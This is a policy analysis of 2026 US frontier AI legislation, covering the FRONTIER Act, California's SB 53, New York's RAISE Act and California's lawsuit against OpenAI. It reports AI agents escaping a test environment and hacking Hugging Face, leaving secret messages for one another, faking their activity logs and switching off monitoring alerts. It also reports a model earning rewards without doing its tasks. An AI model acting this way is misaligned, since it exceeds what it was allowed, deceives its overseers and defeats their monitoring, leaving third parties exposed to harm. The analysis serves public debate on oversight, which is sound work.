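Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. Houchin linked it to an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment (Trahan's office). The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stronger than any state law in several respects. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

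| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Published framework; annual compliance audit; summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
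| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

A developer that has raised billions from investors but earns little would probably count as large under the FRONTIER Act's spending test, which closes a gap left by the states' revenue test.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations. This official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

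**Model cards.** Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, which the sponsors call a model card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Like SB 53's report, it would cover the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. A developer could delay publication for a confidential release on security grounds if it sent the report to the Under Secretary.

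The duty to publish a framework resembles SB 53's, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. California, New York and Illinois largely let each company decide how much to commit to in its framework.

Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028. Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.

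The verifier would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Someone would have to assess the quality of a company's precautions, an assessment the state laws do not require. But the test is hard to apply, because a verifier who thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster must weigh that against medical or economic gains that are also guesses. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

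A bad assessment would not stop a release by itself. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill has no general requirement that the company adopt the corrections. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

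Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This should encourage people to enter a profession that barely exists, but it removes a common reason for auditors to be careful. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients, so a slow or unwilling administration could postpone it.

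The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. Its definition of an incident is broader than California's or New York's, and would include the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a cyber weapon, which Wiener had removed from SB 53 except where the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

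The maximum fine for breaking these rules would be $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million. If the government punished one in ten such violations, the fine would deter those worth up to $10 million to the company, compared with $100,000 for a single violation of SB 53. Unlike in California, smaller frontier developers could also be fined. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue if the federal government did not, but would have to pause the case if federal lawyers later brought their own.

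### An emergency power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has enacted such a power. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement, and would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

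The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days in June, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before an ordinary lawsuit could begin. But the bill would have required him to state his grounds, set conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days.

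Under the bill, any federal official, including the president, could also restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. This would prevent another informal letter on those grounds, but might not prevent one based on export controls or a lesser security concern.

The power is also optional, since the Secretary "may" issue an order and the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, could not force one. Companies would have strong legal duties to publish, report and accept audits, but protection against a catastrophe would depend on the Secretary, whom the president can fire at will.

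### What states would have to give up

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors aimed the provision at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The provision has no end date. Keith's report of the December panel attributes the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but that limit comes from the June draft.

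States could keep their laws on children's safety, businesses' use of AI, general consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Their whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three listed areas. The FRONTIER Act itself includes no whistleblower protections, although the June draft included some.

The bill's bar on state laws protects more companies than its federal duties cover. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including developers below 10^26 operations, who would have no duties under the bill. A state could not require catastrophic-risk reports from a company with a small but dangerous biological model, and the Under Secretary could not extend the federal rules to that company either. Newsom's 2024 complaint that lawmakers were ignoring small models would apply more strongly to this bill, because no other level of government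 could fill the gap.

The timing also favours developers. Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty before the federal duty applied. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date", asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

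It is unclear how far courts would extend the bar. Read literally, the three areas do not include a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047. But a developer would have a reasonable case that such a state ban conflicted with the federal emergency power. The word "new" is also ambiguous. A state could claim that a law already in force imposes nothing new, though the sponsors' summary would count against that reading.

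The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, perhaps on a package combining the separate bills.

### Trahan's rewrite

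On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does and would lose only weaker ones. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

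According to the same Politico report, the new version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build more advanced ones with few people involved, known as recursive self-improvement. A developer's own use of AI in research can make its next model more capable well before outsiders have a product to examine. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act addresses this directly, though both require summaries of the risks from internal use.

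Under a federal floor, somebody must still decide which law is stricter. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours. But it also protects some whistleblowers, and the July bill does not. If courts compared whole statutes, SB 53 might be preempted despite its stronger parts. If they compared one provision at a time, companies would have to follow the strictest rule on each point, and the "patchwork" they complain about would remain. At the December panel, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested a simpler approach, saying Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts in the usual way.

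Schruers told the same panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national standard. A federal floor would not guarantee one, but it would end differences created by weaker state laws, and states might have less reason to write new laws if the federal standard were high. Schruers's group was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising even the July bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

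### A voluntary accord and a call for mandatory rules

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, OpenAI publicly asked for binding national rules. In his essay of 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, argued for "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would build on safeguards the states had already agreed on. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal agencies to deal with the risks. But OpenAI could still oppose any particular bill, and Lehane's proposal leaves open how much room states would keep to make their own rules.

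Twenty days later, on 29 September, OpenAI signed the White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord's promise of external audits is not legally binding, so a company that withdraws or hires a lenient auditor breaks no new law. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers use government-licensed verifiers, give those verifiers access to unredacted records and let the government see the results.

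The accord could help or hurt the bill. Trump and the companies can argue that audits are already happening, so a statute is unnecessary. Supporters of the bill can reply that companies that already accept voluntary audits have less reason to resist mandatory ones. The accord could also produce evidence about whether outside auditors can do the work, but only if the companies disclose enough about the audits for others to judge.

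### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become Speaker when the new Congress meets in January.

Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This is weaker evidence of demand for frontier regulation than it appears, because the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which affect electricity bills and local land as well as AI. Some voters who object to data centres may have no opinion on audits of frontier models.

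So far, the new majority has committed more firmly to investigations than to any particular statute. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for their subpoenas. Incoming leaders have said they will examine AI companies, the Trump administration's chip exports and White House ties to the industry. These inquiries could uncover evidence for legislation, but they would not place any ongoing legal duty on developers.

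The legislative proposals vary widely:

- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.
- Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.
- Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
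- Mark Warner wants a process for testing models led by NIST.
- Maria Cantwell's framework centres on prompt reports of incidents, such as losing control of an AI agent.
- Scott Wiener, newly elected to the House, proposes independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection.

Democrats could combine several of these proposals, since testing, incident reporting and shutdown rules are compatible. Sanders's pause is harder to fit into a bill that needs Republican votes. Some Republicans have shown interest in AI legislation. In November, Nathaniel Moran of Texas became a co-chair, with two Democrats, of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Hawley has sponsored a bill with Senator Chris Murphy to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

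### Sixty votes, a veto and several committees

The Democrats' 56 senators are four short of the 60 they need to bring most bills to a final vote. Hawley might supply one of the missing votes, since he has sponsored a bill to require testing before release. Democrats cannot easily get around this threshold with a budget bill, because the Byrd rule would probably exclude most duties on developers, which have little to do with the budget.

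Trump could then veto the bill. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. On the December figures, a united Democratic party would still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A frontier statute before January 2029 will therefore probably need Trump's consent or a large Republican revolt. He has not publicly committed to vetoing the FRONTIER Act, but his March framework called for a light national standard and his June order ruled out using its testing programme for mandatory licences.

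The Democratic victory may have made a deal with Trump harder. Preemption was the main thing Obernolte could offer Republicans and the industry in return for audits and an emergency power. Trahan's rewrite withdraws much of it, which should please her party and the state legislators who opposed the June draft but gives Trump less reason to sign. If Democrats restore the July version to win his signature, they will lose some of the groups that want regulation most. A compromise is possible, since Warner has said that preemption can make sense in the long run under certain conditions, but the parties disagree about what federal protection would justify it.

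One possible bargain would keep floor preemption and offer companies another benefit, such as a single reporting form or an audit that every state accepts. This would reduce paperwork without stopping states from adding stronger safeguards, and Illinois and California have already made some provision for accepting equivalent federal standards. But nobody has shown that Trump or the large developers would accept it in place of broader preemption.

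Committee rivalry could delay even a bill that has the votes. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI, which might bring the competing bills before one group of members. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Cantwell, who is in line to succeed Cruz at the Commerce Committee, has her own framework to promote.

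In late 2026, members of Congress were paying more attention to hardware than to models. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and sales to China. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes rules on data centres' energy costs. The FRONTIER Act had no comparable vote. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee.

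## Have the laws in force changed what developers do?

There is no federal statute, so the evidence on how frontier law works in practice comes almost entirely from California, where SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year after that. During those eleven months in California, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, but under much older laws.

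### A year of published frameworks

Most large developers had written frameworks before the law required them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published some version by the autumn of 2025, so the visible change at the turn of the year was mostly in form. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which is reasonable for a company that wants to say more than the law requires. But SB 53 requires a company to follow only the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is probably not much easier to enforce than it was in 2025.

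It is harder to tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outsiders have little evidence because the companies' reports to Cal OES are confidential and the agency's first anonymized totals are not due until 2027.

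Checking what developers do will get harder as more models cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, Nolan (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classed it, as a precaution, as its first model with "High" cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, and the two sides disagreed about whether the framework then required extra safeguards. OpenAI disputed the allegation, saying that the framework's language was ambiguous and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to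 clarify it.

SB 53 was bound to produce disputes like this, because each company writes the rule it must follow. If OpenAI's clarification narrowed the framework's commitments, it may have been a material change, which the company must publish with its reasons within 30 days. If it only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI owed the public nothing more. A company in this position will prefer to call a change a clarification. Only the attorney general can ask a court to decide, and he is not publicly known to have done so.

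The episode is still slight evidence that the law has had some effect. In 2026 OpenAI was accused of breaking the law, whereas in 2025 a critic could only have accused it of breaking a promise. OpenAI responded by arguing about what its framework meant, as a party to a contract might.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No one is known to have been injured.

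SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days. At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and the theft of a developer's customer list, for example, should not be reportable. But in this case a developer's own models broke in, against the developer's wishes, which is close to the danger that Wiener wrote the law to address.

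Snow's answer follows from the definition, at least for the most part. The enacted text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or access or changes to them without permission, if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The agents broke into another company's systems, and no public account says that the weights of an OpenAI model got out. Even if they had, nobody was hurt.
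2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct was of the right kind, since catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The scale was far too small, since nobody has publicly claimed anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents for days. Again, nobody was hurt.
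4. A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is necessary.

So the incident was reportable only if the deception clause covered it. The case that it did is stronger than Snow's answer suggests. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log plainly deceives whoever monitors it. The review came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, so he may not have known of it.

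OpenAI's best answer is that all this happened during a test, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to draw out the deception itself. Mission Local's summary of the law omits that limit and says that the incident must occur "outside of an evaluation", which would clear OpenAI. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Such a test may make deception more likely, especially if the developer has removed the usual safeguards, but that does not mean it is designed to draw out deception.

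The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to apply, since the statute gives no baseline for the increase. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the attack, which helps the case for reporting. The company called it "evidence" that capable agents could now get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But breaking into one AI company is very different from killing 50 people, and a court might want evidence that connects the two. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, and Snow's remark was not a ruling. If OpenAI did not report, the attorney general could still argue in court that it should have.

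An incident that OpenAI disclosed in early October may fit the deception clause better. According to the Associated Press's summary of the state's lawsuit, agents that OpenAI was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The agents were doing work rather than being tested, so the exception for tests would not obviously apply. Whether the clause applies would still depend on whether they deceived anyone or simply had more access than they should have. Any report to Cal OES is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

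Apart from deception, SB 53 requires developers to report only harm that has already happened. Other safety laws also cover near misses. American airlines must immediately tell federal investigators about a flight control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely, because the same problem may cause a crash on another flight. Reports of near misses involving AI models are useful for the same reason, since an agency that hears only about harm will learn of a new danger too late to do much about it.

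### Three other definitions

California and New York had both written broader definitions and then discarded them. The comparison below assumes that each text was in force in July 2026 and that OpenAI's models were large enough for it to apply. The second assumption is very likely true, although OpenAI does not publish its training costs.

| Text | Kind of incident that fits best | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline |
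|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Deceiving the developer to get round its controls | Arguable; Cal OES said no | 15 days |
| SB 1047, as sent to the governor | A model acting unasked, or a critical failure of controls | Probably | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as passed | A model acting unasked, or a critical failure of controls | Almost certainly | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Deceiving the developer to get round its controls | Arguable, as under SB 53 | 72 hours |

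SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. The bill's clause on stolen or escaped model weights does not cover this incident, because the agents escaped from a test environment but the weights, as far as anyone has said, did not. The clause on unauthorized use does not cover it either, since it required that the use cause or materially enable a critical harm.

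The remaining two clauses fit the incident well. One covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is nearly what OpenAI says happened. The company could reply that its staff had asked the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The other covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the isolated environment failed at its main purpose when it let hundreds of agents onto the internet.

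SB 1047 might not have covered the July attack, because an incident had to *increase* the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could argue that the attack only revealed a risk that already existed, which is a legalistic point but a fair one. The state could answer that hundreds of uncontrolled agents using stolen credentials on the public internet do increase the danger while they remain there.

The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 avoided this difficulty. It used almost the same four clauses but required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an incident that revealed a danger was enough. The bill applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which might have excluded a research model that never left OpenAI's laboratory in California. But OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 as well as a more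 capable unreleased one, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the company would have had trouble claiming that the whole incident took place outside the state.

Hochul's amendments replaced that definition with California's four kinds of incident. The final act therefore leaves the same uncertainty as SB 53 about what must be reported, but its reporting deadline is shorter. New York's new office can require further reports by regulation, though. When reporters and legislators pressed Newsom's office about the gap in California's law, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". According to Mondaq, the law's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of an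 incident, so the legislature would have to change that without being prompted by the review.

OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a broader definition had required a report within 72 hours of each episode, the agency would have had to sort serious failures from trivial ones, and the company might have put time into forms instead of repairs. But 80 reports from one of the world's largest AI companies is a manageable number, and the agency would have known by early summer that containment was failing often.

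### Would the stricter bill have made a difference?

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He told Mission Local he believed the bill would have covered the incident because it could have applied in several ways. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said California could have had mandatory audits under way and a duty on companies to take further measures against loss of control. Wiener was running for Congress when he made his comments, and the incident helped his case, but he is probably right about the duty to report.

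It is less clear what the report would have achieved. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and it disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, the attorney general would have received a report at about the same time as the press release, though the company could not have declined so easily to answer the questions that came with the report.

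An earlier report could have mattered much more. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the reporting deadline would have started running once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI's staff saw and understood those signs, a report would have been due before the agents reached Hugging Face. If they missed the signs, no deadline would have helped, and a rule on monitoring would have been more useful.

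SB 1047 had no such rule, though its yearly audits came close. An auditor might have found the weak test environment, or might have examined paperwork and missed it. The bill's strongest provision, a ban on using unreasonably dangerous models, would not have prevented the July test because it exempted evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they got out.

Under SB 1047, the public would have learned more about the incident. Nearly everything known about it comes from OpenAI or from investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would not have needed OpenAI's permission to check whether it had followed its own protocol.

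Most of the original opponents of SB 1047 have not publicly changed their position. Most of the eight members of Congress who asked for the veto declined to comment or did not reply to Mission Local. Lofgren and Khanna said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating. OpenAI has changed its position more, at least in public. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

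### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. California elects its attorney general separately from its governor, so the decision to sue did not depend on Newsom's view of frontier regulation. Bonta had economic reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

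The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight.

The unfair competition claim rests on a statute that forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta says that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it was breaking its own internal policies and going ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. To show that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state need only prove that it was likely to deceive people, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie.

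Public nuisance doctrine, which California put in its Civil Code in 1872, lets public officials act against conduct that harms a whole community. People have used it against polluted rivers and disorderly houses. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely. The state will have to show that the danger is continuing, since a judge cannot order a company to remove a nuisance that no longer exists.

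In its complaint, California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this figure is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta was less precise in his public statement, where he described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 attacks. Some of the cases may have been trivial, but the state says it cannot tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

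Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the total depends on how the court counts violations. In California's successful case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the courts counted individual communications, and the penalties came to about $302 million on appeal in 2022.

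OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office. The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it also had less excuse for being surprised.

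No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### Where SB 53 stands in the case

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the ban on unlawful business practices lets the state rely on a breach of another statute, but the state has not presented the case to the public that way.

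This seems odd at first, because SB 53 has rules on several of the things Bonta alleges. He accuses OpenAI of not following its own policies, misleading the public about safety and, according to NPR, discouraging staff from speaking up. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the penalty he is seeking.

Bonta is not known to have explained the choice, but the wording of the two laws suggests a reason. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, so the state would probably have to argue that OpenAI's assurances related to dangers on that scale. To claim that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to identify a specific broken promise in a document that the company drafted. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta can rely on anything OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, whatever the size of the danger. At his press conference, he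 compared AI with cars and toys and said, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

Officials in states without frontier laws used the same kind of general authority. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an account of the incident from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Bonta had additional leverage from a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

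General laws applied to the incident because they did not depend on lawmakers foreseeing it. SB 53's drafters had to predict how a model might go wrong, and they listed injuries, billion-dollar losses and deception. The law on unfair practices lets a judge decide what counts as unfair, so it can cover an event nobody expected. Congress may also be less likely to override it, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53's main duties but leave general consumer protection law to the states.

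### The limits of suing afterwards

The same vagueness makes general law a poor guide in advance. No statute told OpenAI how strong a test environment had to be or how closely its staff had to watch it. NPR reports that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. That may be enough for a court to rule against it. But another developer reading the complaint would learn only that the state considers OpenAI's precautions too weak, not what precautions would have been adequate.

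Cases like this can take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000 on a public nuisance theory. An appeals court upheld the finding against three companies in 2017, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows that the danger is urgent. Without such an order, OpenAI could train several generations of models before a trial. The case may also end in a settlement, which would bind OpenAI but leave other companies without a ruling to guide them.

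Officials also lacked information. Bonta learned of the attack when the public did and served his subpoena two months later. His investigation has produced a figure of more than 80 episodes, which SB 53 had not made public, but the state says it is still waiting for the details. A law requiring a report on each episode would have given officials the facts without a subpoena dispute, and they might have acted before July.

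Unlike an ordinary claim for damages, Bonta's suit seeks orders that could prevent later harm. If he wins, a judge would supervise how OpenAI tests its models, which is stronger than anything SB 53 provides. OpenAI has voluntarily changed some of its practices and paused some training, which may help it argue that no order is necessary. An order would apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta would decide for themselves whether to change their practices, unless they were sued too.

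## Does the record show that only law can bind, or that strong law cannot be had?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training, and OpenAI cancelled a release. They did so without a court order, and no frontier statute is known to have required it. The same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. These events are the best test so far of whether companies can restrain themselves.

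### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause. The company dropped the promise from the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others went ahead.

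In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It said no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone, since protecting model weights from the most capable states would probably take help from national security agencies. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

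This is strong evidence that voluntary limits give way, because it comes from the company that had tried hardest to show otherwise. But a company that wants looser commitments also has a reason to blame its competitors.

The pledge had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. They had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that level had strong safeguards of their own. It did not promise to delay in a close race with careless rivals, where the danger is greatest.

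Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before keeping it had become burdensome. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks but did not prevent this, because the pledge was in a voluntary policy and the law lets companies weaken even their statutory frameworks. Anthropic says it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

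The pledge nevertheless lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's executive order, and it had some effect. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count, and legislators then made such frameworks compulsory. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, but the pledge failed where it would have required the most from the company.

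### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 on which the two companies held back their own work.

| Month | Company | What it stopped | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded part of a training run for Mythos Preview | Three days of training | The model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Staff could not check new environments fast enough |
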